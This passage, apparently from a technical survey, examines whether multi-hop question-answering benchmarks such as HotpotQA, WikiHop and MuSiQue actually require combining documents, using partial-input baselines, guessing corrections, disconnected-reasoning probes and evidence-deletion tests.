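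Most long-document benchmarks that test models without the text still give them the question and options, so recalled facts and clues in the options both contribute to the score. *LongBench v2* (2024) reports such scores for four-option questions. GPT-4o got 50.1% with the documents and 33.1% without them. On questions about several documents, it got 44.0% with them and 25.6% without, almost exactly the 25% expected from guessing. Both multi-document scores are multiples of 0.8, which suggests that there were only 125 such questions and that the standard error is about four points. Still, neither memory nor the options seem to have helped GPT-4o much on these questions. A newer model with more stored knowledge could do better without the documents, so the check has to be repeated for each model.

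### Remembering a fact or remembering the test

A model can recall an answer without using the documents, either because it knows the fact or because it saw the test question in training. Keeping the questions secret prevents only the latter. *LiveBrowseComp* stresses that broad knowledge can be enough even when no question has leaked.

Tests for leaked questions can mistake a model's general ability for memorization. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) tested whether six models could fill in hidden parts of 513 MMLU questions, and flagged an average of 72.5% of the questions as memorized. That is far above random guessing, but a capable model can also fill in part of a familiar kind of question without having seen it. DeepSeek-R1 had the highest rate of partial matches with hidden options, 76.6%, but no exact matches on hidden words.

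*Seeing Is Locating* (2026) used a better control, place descriptions that had never been published. Its quiz asked models to pick the original description from among altered versions, with a 25% chance of guessing right. GPT-6 Luna picked the original 26.1% of the time for published descriptions and 26.0% for unpublished ones. Jev-1.14 picked it more often, 28.6% of the time for published descriptions and 30.6% for unpublished ones. It couldn't have memorized the unpublished text, so its preference must have come from something in the wording.

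## Trained readers that see one sentence or paragraph at a time

One HotpotQA question asks which government position was held by the actress who played Corliss Archer in the film *Kiss and Tell*. The answer, Chief of Protocol of the United States, is in a sentence about Shirley Temple's adult life. That sentence shares no important words with the question, so a keyword matcher has no basis for choosing it. A trained reader can find it by recognizing that a chief of protocol is a government official. It can do this without identifying who played Corliss Archer, because the documents mention only one government position.

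Restricted readers are trained models that see one sentence or paragraph at a time. They learn to recognize paraphrases and types of answer, but they can't use a fact from one sentence or paragraph to interpret another. When a keyword matcher fails, it is often only because the question and the text use different words. A restricted reader can handle many such differences, so its failures are better evidence that a question needs several documents. However, it can still fail by misreading a single document.

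### How HotpotQA works

Crowd workers wrote the 112,779 questions in *HOTPOTQA* (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018). They saw the opening paragraphs of two Wikipedia articles and had to write a question that required both. A system marks its answer in the text or replies "yes" or "no", and researchers usually score the answer with F1.

Most questions are bridge questions, in which one article leads to the other. To say when the singer and songwriter of Radiohead was born, a reader must first identify him as Thom Yorke and then look up his date of birth. The rest are comparison questions, such as whether Michael Jordan or Kobe Bryant played for more NBA teams. Yang and colleagues noticed that a reader can answer some comparison questions from one article. For example, the article on Iron Maiden is enough to tell whether Iron Maiden or AC/DC is from the UK. The team therefore also asked for yes-or-no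 questions, such as whether the two bands are from the same country.

In the standard version, the system receives ten paragraphs. Two are the gold paragraphs, which the worker used to write the question. The other eight are distractors that a TF-IDF search retrieved using the question as its query. In the open-domain version, the system must search the opening paragraphs of all Wikipedia articles, more than five million of them.

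The researchers also tried to remove easy questions. They checked samples from the most productive workers, and if most of a worker's questions needed only one paragraph, they used that worker's questions only for training. They then trained a neural reader on the remaining questions and kept the ones it couldn't answer confidently for the development and test sets. In a sample of 100 questions from those sets, they judged that about 6% needed only one of the two paragraphs.

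### One sentence at a time

Chen and Durrett tested WikiHop and HotpotQA with a model that scores every sentence separately. It scores a sentence sᵢ in the same way as their no-context network scores a candidate answer:

Sᵢ = h(sᵢ)ᵀ W h(q)

The model converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

pᵢ = e^Sᵢ / Σ e^Sⱼ, summed over all sentences j

Training raises the total probability of the sentences that contain the right answer. At test time, the model picks the sentence with the highest score, and its choice counts as correct if that sentence contains the answer. Each sentence's probability depends on the scores of all the sentences, but the model can't use a fact from one sentence when scoring another.

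A stronger version, based on the neural reader BiDAF, compares the individual words of each sentence with those of the question before scoring the sentence. The table gives the percentage of development questions for which each method picked a sentence containing the answer.

| | WikiHop | HotpotQA | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sentence | 6.5 | 5.4 | 22.1 |
| Simple version | 60.9 | 45.4 | 70.0 |
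| Stronger version | 66.1 | 57.2 | 88.0 |

SQuAD is included for comparison because few of its questions need several sentences. The stronger version did worse on the two multi-hop benchmarks than on SQuAD, as it should, but it still found the answer's location for more than half of their questions.

The 66.1% isn't directly comparable to TF-IDF's 25.6% on WikiHop, because this model only has to pick a sentence containing the answer. In the Mumbai example, it would get credit for picking a sentence that lists the countries around the Arabian Sea, including India, even though the sentence gives no reason to prefer India to Iran. Chen and Durrett acknowledge that some HotpotQA sentences also contain several plausible answers, but they say this affects only a minority of questions.

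Their paper compares the 57.2% with the answer F1 of about 56 that BiDAF++ got when it read all the paragraphs together. They suggest that BiDAF++ might be doing only strong single-sentence reasoning. But these figures also measure different tasks. In slides for a talk on the paper, Chen and Durrett give a fairer comparison, in which the sentence-by-sentence model had to produce the answer itself. It scored 50.8, and BiDAF++ scored 58.7. Seeing all the paragraphs together therefore added at most about eight points to BiDAF++'s score.

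Word overlap explains some of the restricted model's success. One HotpotQA question asks for the head office city of a hotel company that the Oberoi family is part of. The first gold paragraph connects the family with the Oberoi Group, and the second describes the Oberoi Group as a hotel company with its head office in Delhi. The sentence about Delhi shares "Oberoi", "hotel", "company", "head" and "office" with the question. Another paragraph mentions a technology company's head offices in Mountain View and Dubai, but it shares fewer words with the question. A keyword matcher could therefore go straight to the right sentence here, unlike in the Shirley Temple example.

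### One paragraph at a time

A model limited to single sentences will miss some answers that depend on two neighboring sentences of the same article. Min and colleagues instead limited their model to one paragraph at a time, which better suits a test of cross-document reasoning. BERT receives the question and one paragraph, and marks the most likely answer in the text. It scores three possible replies (the marked answer, "yes" and "no") and how likely the paragraph is to contain no answer. The program repeats this separately for all ten paragraphs and takes the answer from the paragraph with the lowest "no answer" score.

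This model reached an F1 of 67.08 on the development questions, while the best system on the leaderboard in March 2019 scored 69.76 on the test questions. HotpotQA's original baseline, a BiDAF-style reader that could combine paragraphs, scored 58.28 on the development questions. Reading single paragraphs better evidently improved F1 more than combining paragraphs did, at least in the way the older reader combined them.

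Much of the model's success came from recognizing the expected type of answer. When Min and colleagues cut each question to five words, starting from the question word, the F1 fell only to 52.13. The Corliss Archer question becomes "What government position was held", which is enough to find the answer if the paragraphs mention only one such position.

The model scored 54.46 on comparisons that always require both paragraphs, such as whether Arthur Conan Doyle or Penelope Lively was born first. That is close to guessing between two options. It scored much higher, 70.54, on comparisons that can be answered from one paragraph, such as whether Henry Roth or Robert Erskine Childers was from England. This gap suggests that the restriction to one paragraph works. It also means the high overall score must come mainly from bridge questions.

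### Why one paragraph is often enough

Min and colleagues then tested people on 200 bridge questions. One group of graduate students in language processing saw all ten paragraphs and got an F1 of 87.37. Another group saw nine, without the gold paragraph that leads to the answer, and got 82.06. Some of the second group may have known the missing fact, but the result still makes it hard to argue that BERT was using patterns that only a machine could find.

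To find the causes, the researchers sorted 100 bridge questions by hand, taking all ten paragraphs into account.

| What the question requires | Questions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Both gold paragraphs | 27 | The city of the university where Ralph Hefferline taught; the paragraphs mention several universities |
| One paragraph, because the distractors are weak | 35 | The actress's government position; only one actress in the paragraphs held one |
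| One paragraph, because the question has redundant details | 26 | The industrialist and "father of modern American shipbuilding" who founded Kaiser Ventures; the company had only one founder |
| One paragraph, because the question has only one step | 8 | The release date of an album by Poison |
| Unclear, because the marked answer is wrong or ambiguous | 4 | |

By this count, 69% of bridge questions needed only one paragraph, compared with Yang and colleagues' estimate of 6% for all questions. The samples differ, but the main reason for the gap is probably that the two teams used different criteria. One of Yang and colleagues' examples of multi-hop reasoning is the question of which former Pittsburgh Pirate was nicknamed "The Cobra". One paragraph lists former Pirates, and the other gives Dave Parker's nickname. You need both to confirm every detail in the question, but the second is enough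 to answer it if nobody else in the ten paragraphs is called the Cobra.

Better distractors could make the 35 questions in the second group require both paragraphs, but they wouldn't help with the next 34. They are also hard to find, because a restricted reader can learn to handle many distractors when researchers retrain it.

### Searching all of Wikipedia

The open-domain version seems to avoid the problem of weak distractors, since Wikipedia has articles on many actresses who held government positions. In that version, the single-paragraph model scored only 38.40 when it read the ten paragraphs that a TF-IDF search ranked highest, compared with 48.87 for the best published system.

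Most of this drop doesn't come from a need to combine facts while reading. The model scored 67.08 with ten paragraphs and 39.12 with 500 search results. When Min and colleagues added the two gold paragraphs to those 500, it scored 53.12, about four fifths of its original score. So the model lost about 14 of the 28 points because the search missed gold paragraphs, and the other 14 because it had many more distractors to reject.

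Finding the evidence can still take two steps, even when one paragraph is enough to answer the question. The question about the Congolese nature reserve doesn't mention bonobos, so a keyword search using the question misses the bonobo paragraph. A system would have to find the paragraph on the reserve first and then search for bonobos.

### Joining answers from separate parts

A restricted reader shows that a system can answer a question without combining paragraphs, but not whether a full reader, which sees all the paragraphs at once, combines them. *Is Multihop QA in DiRe Condition?* (Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) presents a test for full readers. DiRe stands for "disconnected reasoning", which means reaching an answer by joining results from separate parts of the evidence without connecting the facts in them.

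Their example question is which country became independent when the Cold War started. One paragraph dates the start of the Cold War to 1947, and another gives the same year for India's independence. If no other paragraph gives a date for a country's independence, a model can answer "India" without using the first paragraph.

Suppose a question has two gold paragraphs, f₁ and f₂. The researchers remove f₁, run the model on everything else, and record its answer a₁ and its confidence s(a₁). They then put f₁ back, remove f₂, and record a₂ and s(a₂). The probe answer is whichever of the two has the higher confidence:

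probe answer = a₁ if s(a₁) > s(a₂), otherwise a₂

The model never sees both gold paragraphs in the same run, so it can't have connected them. The DiRe score is then

DiRe = average over all questions of min(F1 with all paragraphs, F1 of the probe answer)

Taking the lower value for each question prevents a correct probe answer from counting if the model normally gets that question wrong. Here are four invented questions:

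| Question | F1 with all paragraphs | F1 of the probe answer | Lower value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| 4 | 80 | 50 | 50 |
| **Average** | **70** | | **37.5** |

The model could have earned 37.5 of its 70 points without connecting the gold paragraphs. The test attributes the other 32.5 to combining facts.

When there are more than two supporting facts, the researchers try every way of splitting them into two groups and use the split that gives the best probe answer. Three facts can be split in three ways and four facts in seven. A model that connects two facts but ignores the third therefore still counts as disconnected.

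Trivedi and colleagues applied the test to XLNet, a pretrained language model that they had trained on HotpotQA. By this test, only 17.5 of XLNet's 71.9 points came from combining facts. A version of HotpotQA's original baseline scored 60.2 when given all the paragraphs, and about as many of its points came from combining facts. Nearly all of XLNet's 12-point lead could therefore have come from reading separate parts better.

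The unusual inputs might have confused the models, so the researchers repeated the test after briefly training the models on 1% and 5% of the probe data. The results barely changed. The researchers also ran the test on a version of XLNet that reads one paragraph at a time. Its probe score was nearly identical to its ordinary score, as expected for a model that can't combine information across paragraphs.

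The test can also measure a benchmark instead of a model, by training a model on the probe data so that it can learn whatever shortcuts work there. XLNet trained this way reached 59.8 without seeing both gold paragraphs together. HotpotQA also asks systems to identify the supporting paragraphs, but this does not rule out shortcuts, since XLNet scored up to 91.2 on that task under the same restriction.

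The split between 17.5 and 54.4 points is approximate. XLNet could have scored the 54.4 points through disconnected reasoning, but it may have scored some of them by connecting the facts when it saw them together. The share from combining facts can also be overstated, because the model may find the right answer in one run but be more confident of a wrong one in the other. Trivedi and colleagues also warn that the test is unfair to a model that already knows one of the facts and correctly connects it with the other.

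Later researchers have used the test to compare model designs. *Single Sequence Prediction over Reasoning Graphs for Multi-hop QA* (2023) reports less disconnected reasoning in a model given a graph of the links between paragraphs than in a similar model without one.

### Language models since 2023

The models in these experiments date from 2020 or earlier and were trained on the benchmarks' own questions. *Seemingly Plausible Distractors in Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Bhuiya, Schlegel and Winkler, 2024) ran a DiRe test on Llama-2-13B, a general language model given only a few examples in its prompt. The model scored 68.7 on ordinary HotpotQA questions and 44.2 when the paragraph that leads to the answer was missing.

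They conclude that language models exploit HotpotQA's shortcuts even without training on it. The comparison is rough because the first score comes from 4,174 examples and the second from 5,000. The same model scored only about 50 on HotpotQA in their other experiments, so the 4,174 examples may have been unusually easy. A model can also fill in a missing fact from memory, which isn't a shortcut specific to HotpotQA.

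Another of their experiments suggests that Llama-2 relied on shortcuts less than older models did. They gave it 1,000 questions, along with the two simpler questions that make up each one. When it answered a full question correctly, it had failed at least one of the simpler ones about a fifth of the time, compared with nearly half for earlier trained models. However, it often failed to combine facts: for 25% of the questions, it answered both simpler questions correctly but got the full question wrong.

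Llama-2 is far behind current models. In *Track, Rank, Crack* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored between 74.1 and 77.8 on HotpotQA with five standard methods for multi-step questions. That is only 7 to 11 points above BERT's 2019 score from reading one paragraph at a time. BERT was trained on HotpotQA and could learn how the answers are usually worded, so the gap is a poor measure of how much better the newer model reads. Still, a score in the seventies on HotpotQA is weak evidence of cross-document reasoning.

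Other work suggests that newer models are good at using scattered evidence. *Failure Modes in Multi-Hop QA* (2026) found that models that reason at length before answering did as well when many irrelevant documents were added as when they received only the relevant ones. However, a model that needs only one of the relevant documents could produce the same result.

Researchers could easily run a restricted-reader test on a current model by giving it the question with one document at a time, asking for an answer and a confidence level each time, and keeping the most confident answer. But the model may already know the missing fact, so they would also need to run it without documents or use facts it can't have learned. *CRiT-QA* (Yun, Kwon and Kim, 2026) takes the second approach by putting counterfactual names into chains of real facts, and it adds false chains that separate from the right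 one at different steps. Current models did substantially worse on these questions than on standard benchmarks. Some of the drop may come from models' difficulty accepting statements that contradict what they have learned, so it doesn't measure how often they had been using single-document shortcuts.

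## What a high or low baseline score proves

A high score from a baseline that can't combine documents shows that many questions don't require combining them, but it doesn't show how a stronger model answers those questions. A low score rules out only the shortcut that baseline uses. Both conclusions depend on how many of the baseline's right answers were lucky guesses.

### Correcting for guessing

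Suppose a baseline finds the answer to a share k of the questions and guesses at random on the rest. If c is the chance of guessing right, its accuracy is a = k + (1 − k)c. Solving for k gives the standard correction for guessing:

k = (a − c) / (1 − c)

The earlier figure of 16% for TF-IDF on WikiHop is (25.6 − 11.5) / (100 − 11.5). The same calculation for the window baseline's 56.67% on MC500, where chance is 25%, gives 31.67 / 75, or about 42%. The result is almost the same, 41%, for the MC500 questions marked as needing several sentences. The standard errors are about one point for WikiHop and three for MC500.

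When the number of candidates varies, c is higher than one divided by the average number, because questions with few candidates raise it. For WikiHop, which averages 19.8 candidates, dividing one by the average gives 5%, less than half of what random choice scored. For example, if one question has two candidates and another has 38, the average is 20, but a random guesser gets 26% right on average.

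The formula also assumes that a system either finds the answer or guesses at random among all the options. A baseline that always rules out two wrong options out of four, then guesses, scores 50% on average. The correction turns this into 33%, although the baseline never identified an answer. *The Scoring of Multiple Choice Questionnaires* (Chernoff, 1962) models partial knowledge as a separate case.

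The error can also go the other way, because when word matchers fail, they often choose a distractor that resembles the question rather than guessing at random. If a baseline finds 30% of the answers and a distractor misleads it on all the other questions, it scores 30%, which the correction reduces to 7%. TF-IDF scored below chance on MedHop, so the correction gives it a negative share, −6%.

Moore, Roberts and colleagues found in *The Base-Rate Effect on LLM Benchmark Performance* that language models favor some answer letters over others on MMLU, and that this affects their scores. A preference for A gains nothing on average if the right answers are spread evenly over the letters, but if A is right more often than the others, the preference raises the score and looks like knowledge.

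### Why pooling baselines misleads

A researcher who has run several baselines may be tempted to count every question that at least one of them got right. But each extra baseline is another chance to guess. With m independent guessers, the share of questions that at least one gets right is

1 − (1 − c)^m

If three baselines guess independently among four options, the chance that at least one is right is 1 − 0.75³, or about 58%. The table compares pure guessers with baselines that all answer the same 20% of the questions correctly and guess on the rest.

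| Baselines pooled | All guess (%) | All know the same 20% (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 40 |
| 3 | 58 | 66 |
| 5 | 76 | 81 |
| 10 | 94 | 95 |

With ten baselines, the pooled score is almost the same with some knowledge as with none. Applying the usual correction to the 66% in the second row, with c at 25%, gives 55% instead of the true 20%. Setting c to the pooled chance of 58% gives the right result, but only because these imaginary baselines guess independently.

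*Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), a set of very hard questions, made some allowance for lucky guesses when it screened proposed questions on several language models. It accepted a free-form question only if every model got it wrong, but it could accept a multiple-choice question that one model got right. Text-only questions went to six models. If all six were guessing among five options, at least one would be right 74% of the time and at least two 34% of the time, so the allowance prevents only about half of the rejections caused by guessing.

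Reporting only the best of several baselines can overstate performance, because the top score may be partly luck. Yauney and Mimno (2024), in *Stronger Random Baselines for In-Context Learning*, recommend comparing the best score with the expected best score of the same number of random guessers. On 100 four-option questions, the best of ten guessers gets about 32% on average, compared with 25% for a single guesser.

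### Repeated runs and agreement

A lucky guess is unlikely to happen every time, so one remedy is to run a baseline repeatedly and count only the questions it answers reliably. *Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) shows why this matters for language models. A small model was given probability problems that had only 30 different answers in the whole test set. It "solved" them all when it had 8,192 attempts at each problem and any success counted. The paper proposes counting a problem only if the model gets it right in at least a set share of attempts. On a group of harder math tasks, the same model solved 14.9% of the problems in at least 20% of attempts, but only 1.1% in at least 80% of attempts.

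Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2020) tested five language models on *ReClor*, a reading benchmark whose questions come from law and business school admission tests and ask about the logic of a short argument. They gave the models only the four answer options, trained each model four times from different random starting points, and listed the questions that all four versions answered correctly. Four independent guesses would all be right on about four of the 1,000 test questions (0.39%), but each model's list had between 200 and 245. These counts fit the correction for guessing, which turns the models' average accuracies of 42–43% into 22–24%.

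They then combined the five lists, for a total of 440. Some of the increase may come from different models learning different clues, as the researchers intended. But some may also come from luck, and the chance of four lucky answers may be higher than 0.39% because four versions of one model aren't independent. If training gives all four the same useless preference, such as for options that begin with a certain word, they can all be right on the same quarter of the questions. A larger version of BERT, which wasn't used in the selection, got 69.3% of the 440 right from the options alone, so many of them do contain clues that other models can use.

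Repeated runs are no help with a fixed rule like TF-IDF, which gives the same answer each time except when it breaks ties. Here it is more useful to check whether different baselines succeed on the same questions. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, developed a measure for comparing image classifiers that works equally well here. If two systems have accuracies p₁ and p₂ and their successes are unrelated, they should both be right or both be wrong on this share of questions:

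expected = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

Error consistency is (observed − expected) / (1 − expected), the same form as the correction for guessing. If two baselines each get 40% of the questions right and their successes are unrelated, they should agree, by both being right or both being wrong, on 52% of the questions. If they agree on 70%, the consistency is 0.38 and both are right on 25% of the questions instead of the expected 16%, so they are probably using some of the same information.

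The measure is less reliable when the two accuracies are far apart. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) points out that it is always zero if exactly one of the systems is perfect. It also counts two different wrong answers as agreement, which *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) corrects in its own measure. Separating identical wrong answers from different ones matters for keyword baselines because choosing the same wrong candidate suggests a shared rule.

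Two baselines can exploit different shortcuts, so low agreement between them doesn't prove that their correct answers were luck. Counting only the questions that both get right would miss those that only one shortcut solves, while counting the questions that either gets right would include too many lucky guesses. A better way to combine the baselines is to train one ranker on all their scores and have it choose a single answer per question. Its accuracy on new questions then needs only one correction for guessing.

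### Answerable by a shortcut or answered by one

A question is answerable by a shortcut if some system can use that shortcut to get it right. A baseline's accuracy can't show whether a particular model used the shortcut, because the baseline is a different system.

Most of the direct evidence comes from natural language inference, which uses pairs of sentences instead of documents. A system reads a premise and decides whether a second sentence, the hypothesis, is true, false or undetermined. In SNLI, a large benchmark for this task, the premises are image captions. Crowd workers wrote the hypotheses, and their choice of words often left clues to the answer.

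In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) trained RoBERTa on the hypotheses alone, and it got 70% right. A second model, trained on the premises as well, got 91%. To test whether the second model used the premises, they took examples that a simple baseline had answered correctly and rewrote the premise so that a different answer became right. In one example, they changed a girl walking an ox in a green field to a girl riding an ox through the Sahara. This made the hypothesis, that she is riding her ox in a desert, true instead of false. A model that uses only the hypothesis would give the same answer before and after the change.

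RoBERTa got about 73% of the 300 edited SNLI examples right. It did slightly better on 300 examples from a related task, where the system must say whether a new fact makes a statement more or less likely. A simpler model that used the words of both sentences scored 16% on the first set and 24% on the second. RoBERTa had therefore learned to use the premise, even though it could often have answered the training examples without it.

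RoBERTa did not do well in every SNLI group. It scored only 42% in one of the six, where the hypothesis changed from undetermined to true. Its overall score was also 18 points lower than on ordinary SNLI examples. It may sometimes have followed the old clues, or the edited examples may have been harder. Srikanth and Rudinger call strong partial-input baselines "agnostic warning signs", meaning that they suggest a model might be ignoring the context but can't prove it.

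Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023) found in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* that how much models attend to both parts of an input depends on the benchmark. They mismatched the two parts of each example, such as a question and a passage, and measured how often the model changed its answer. Trained models changed between 47% and 82% of their answers on MNLI, another inference benchmark, and more than 95% on three reading benchmarks, although baselines given only part of the input did very well on those three too.

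Models with the same accuracy can differ in how often they change their answers when the sentences in a pair don't match. The language model T5-large scored 89.3% on MNLI and changed 71.5% of its answers when the sentences didn't match. After Elazar and colleagues added mismatched pairs to its training data, it changed 99.7%, but its accuracy was still 89.3%.

Balepur and Rudinger (2024), in *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, built pairs of multiple-choice commonsense questions that share the same two options but have different right answers. A model that ignores the question can't score above 50% on them. Twelve language models ranked in nearly the same order on these 820 questions as on the ordinary ones, with a rank correlation of about 0.9, where 1 means an identical order. The ranking therefore didn't depend much on clues in the options, though the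 models could all still have used such clues to a similar extent without changing it.

These experiments show that a strong model can use information that a shortcut would let it ignore, but not that it combines documents. In SNLI, the whole context is one short premise. In a multi-document benchmark, a model can use one document, and respond differently when that document is replaced with an unrelated one, without combining it with the others.

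A closer equivalent for the Mumbai question would be to call the gardens by their other name, Pherozeshah Mehta Gardens, and edit their article to place them in Karachi. If the documents also include an article on Karachi, a model that follows the chain should change its answer from India to Pakistan.

There is evidence that at least one reading model, BiDAF, relied heavily on a shortcut on WikiHop. Sugawara and colleagues (2018) tested it with only the first word of each question, which left the relation, such as "country of citizenship", but removed the person or thing the question was about. Accuracy fell only from 43.8% to 42.0%. BiDAF could sometimes have guessed the missing subject from the documents, but it evidently made little use of the name that is supposed to start the chain of reasoning.

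### What a low score can miss

Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, showed that a dataset can be trivial even when partial-input baselines fail on it. They made three copies of each SNLI example, gave each copy a different label, and replaced the premise with that label. A system given only the hypothesis can't do better than chance, because each hypothesis appears once with each label, but a system given both sentences can read the answer from the premise.

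A baseline that sees only the premise would detect this at once, so they designed a second dataset to defeat that baseline as well. They added one code word to each premise and another to each hypothesis. The pair of code words determines the answer:

| Word in premise | B in hypothesis | D in hypothesis | F in hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | True | Undetermined | False |
| C | False | True | Undetermined |
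| E | Undetermined | False | True |

Every row and column of the table contains each answer once, so neither word alone helps predict the answer. The two words together always determine it, and a system can learn the table without understanding either sentence.

Feng and colleagues then looked for a similar pattern in the real SNLI data. BERT got 70.1% right from the hypothesis alone. Adding just the last noun of the premise raised this to 74.6%, a gain equal to 15% of the examples it had missed. One hypothesis was "The young boy is crying" and the added noun was "camera". In the training data, children near a camera were often smiling, so BERT correctly answered "false". A person could learn something about the scene from the noun, but not enough to conclude that the boy isn't crying.

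The 15% figure is specific to SNLI and shouldn't be expected on a document benchmark. The logical point still applies, because a pattern can be spread across documents just as it can be split between two sentences. If the right answer always appeared in two documents and every distractor in only one, a reader that sees one document at a time might score no better than chance, while a program that counts how many documents contain each candidate answer would get every question right without connecting any facts. Running different kinds of baselines makes it more likely that one will detect such a pattern, but no set of baselines can cover every possible shortcut.

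### Strong models on the questions baselines miss

Researchers can also report a strong model's score separately on the questions that the baselines got right and those they missed. Yu and colleagues did this for ReClor, calling the 440 questions on their combined list of baseline successes "easy" and the other 560 "hard". The strong models received the full passage, question and options.

| | Easy (%) | Hard (%) |
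|---|---|---|
| GPT (the 2018 model) | 73.0 | 23.8 |
| RoBERTa, large version | 75.5 | 40.0 |
| The same, trained on RACE first | 78.9 | 54.3 |
| Graduate students | 57.1 | 67.2 |

The first model scored 45.4% overall even though it did no better than chance on the hard questions. Extra training on RACE raised RoBERTa's score by only three points on the easy questions but by 14 on the hard ones, so the training probably improved more than the model's use of clues in the options. The students did somewhat better on the hard questions, but they answered only 100 questions in total.

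The system used to split questions into easy and hard has to be different from the one under test. Sugawara and colleagues defined a question as hard partly by whether their own system got it wrong after seeing only its first two words. On MCTest, that same system then scored 4.3% on the hard questions, far below the 25% expected from guessing. It was probably repeating the mistakes that had put those questions in the hard group, since its score on the full set was almost the same with the first two words (33.9%) as with the whole question (34.3%).

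Selecting questions that baselines miss also increases the share of faulty ones, which any system is likely to miss. Sugawara and colleagues sampled 30 hard and 30 easy WikiHop questions and judged 13 of the hard ones and 10 of the easy ones unsolvable. Only 10 of the hard questions were fully valid. The samples are too small to measure the difference well, but a strong model's low score on such a subset could easily be due to bad questions.

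## Removing documents to see whether a full reader used them

Evidence deletion removes documents from a strong model's input, whereas the tests so far mostly give a weak system all the evidence. If the Mumbai question needs both the gardens article and the Mumbai article, a model that answers "India" should stop doing so when either one is missing.

Welbl and colleagues ran two early experiments of this kind with the neural readers BiDAF and FastQA. In the first, they gave the readers only the gold chain, the documents that lead from the question's subject to the right answer. In the second, they kept only the documents that mention a candidate answer. The table gives accuracy on the masked test questions.

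| | All documents | Gold chain only | Only documents with a candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF, WikiHop | 54.5 | 81.2 | 44.6 |
| FastQA, WikiHop | 35.8 | 65.3 | 38.0 |
| BiDAF, MedHop | 33.7 | 99.3 | 30.4 |
| FastQA, MedHop | 31.3 | 51.8 | 28.6 |

### Selecting documents and combining them

BiDAF gained 27 points on WikiHop when it was given only the documents in the gold chain, so selecting the right documents was a large part of its difficulty. The gain doesn't show that BiDAF could combine those documents, because a gold chain contains few wrong candidates and, as Welbl and colleagues point out, a reader can learn what the placeholders look like. MedHop abstracts tend to discuss a single drug, so a reader that picks any placeholder it finds could come close to BiDAF's 99.3%.

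The second experiment tests more directly whether a model combines documents. The gardens article would be removed because it names no country, while the articles on Mumbai and the Arabian Sea would stay. The model still sees every mention of every candidate, but loses the text that connects the gardens with Mumbai. BiDAF's ten-point drop on WikiHop is far too large to be chance, and Welbl and colleagues conclude that the model used information across documents. FastQA did slightly better without the removed documents, so it evidently got little from them.

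One result doesn't fit this explanation well. On the validated WikiHop questions, which people had judged to need several documents, BiDAF's accuracy fell only from 59.8% to 57.7%. If broken chains had caused the ten-point drop, accuracy on these questions should have fallen at least as much. The removed documents may have helped in some other way, such as by showing what kind of thing the subject is.

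### The Behavioral Necessity Rate

Removing many documents at once doesn't reveal which of them mattered. Tao and colleagues instead removed the evidence for one step at a time and checked whether the model still got the question right. Their Behavioral Necessity Rate (BNR) counts only questions that the model answers correctly with all the evidence. If there are n such questions, and question i has hᵢ pieces of evidence to delete, then

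BNR = (1/n) × Σ (deletions that make the answer to question i wrong / hᵢ), summed over those n questions

Here are four invented questions:

| Question | Pieces of evidence | Right with all the evidence? | Deletions that make it wrong | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | Yes | 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 4 | Yes | 1 | 25% |
| 3 | 2 | Yes | 0 | 0% |
| 4 | 2 | No | Not counted | – |

The rate is the average of the three shares, 25%. Averaging within each question first keeps long chains from counting more than short ones.

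A high rate can be misleading on its own. Suppose a system picks at random among ten names every time it runs. It gets 10% of the questions right, and after any deletion it gets those wrong at a rate of about 90%. Tao and colleagues therefore also deleted a similar amount of background text that isn't part of the evidence, as a control. The random system would lose just as many answers in the control, showing that its high rate doesn't come from using the evidence.

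Another way to keep the amount of text constant is to replace the removed passage with an irrelevant one. *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* (2026) does this to test whether a program can detect missing evidence, because the program could detect a plain deletion by counting the passages.

### The audit of existing benchmarks

Tao and colleagues tested three 2026 models, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Qwen 3.7 Max, on 790 questions from MuSiQue and 300 each from HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA. For MuSiQue, they deleted a whole supporting paragraph at a time. For the other two, they deleted the supporting sentences from one article. The table shows results averaged across the three models.

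| | BNR | All evidence | Control deletion | One piece deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 16.6 | 81.2 | 81.5 | 69.7 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 17.0 | 88.6 | 89.1 | 74.5 |
| MuSiQue | 27.4 | 87.4 | 87.3 | 65.4 |

The control deletion barely changed accuracy, so the models used the supporting evidence to some extent. But most of their correct answers stayed correct when any one piece of that evidence was removed. The models also differed little, with rates from 25.2% to 28.9% on MuSiQue.

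The rates were even lower on FRAMES, a benchmark of questions that draw on several Wikipedia articles. On a selected set of 81 questions, the models scored 97.5% to 98.8%, and their rates were 6.6% to 8.1%. FRAMES doesn't mark the steps of its questions, so a language model had to infer them and quote the evidence for each. Deleting those quotations can leave the same fact elsewhere in a long article, which would lower the rate.

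### Why answers survive

HotpotQA's 16.6% is too low for single-paragraph shortcuts to be the main explanation. Each question has two pieces of evidence. If a model needed only the piece containing the answer, it would fail when that piece was deleted but not when the other was, for a failure rate of 50%. An average of 16.6% means that, for at least two thirds of the questions the model had answered correctly, it was still right whichever piece was deleted.

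These answers must have come from one of the shortcuts described earlier: memory, unmarked evidence (here perhaps the rest of the same article), or a surface cue, such as the two options named in a comparison question. The deletion result is the same for all three, so it can't show which one the reader used.

Yun and colleagues give two examples of how further tests can separate these causes. In the first, a language model with no documents correctly named Mike Medavoy as a founder of the company that distributed the film *UHF*, so it didn't need the text. In the second, the model had to name the county of Mark Dismore's birthplace, given only a paragraph about Greenfield, a city in Hancock County, Indiana. It correctly answered "Hancock County". But when asked where Dismore was born, it replied that the question was unanswerable, so it had probably just picked the county mentioned in the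 paragraph.

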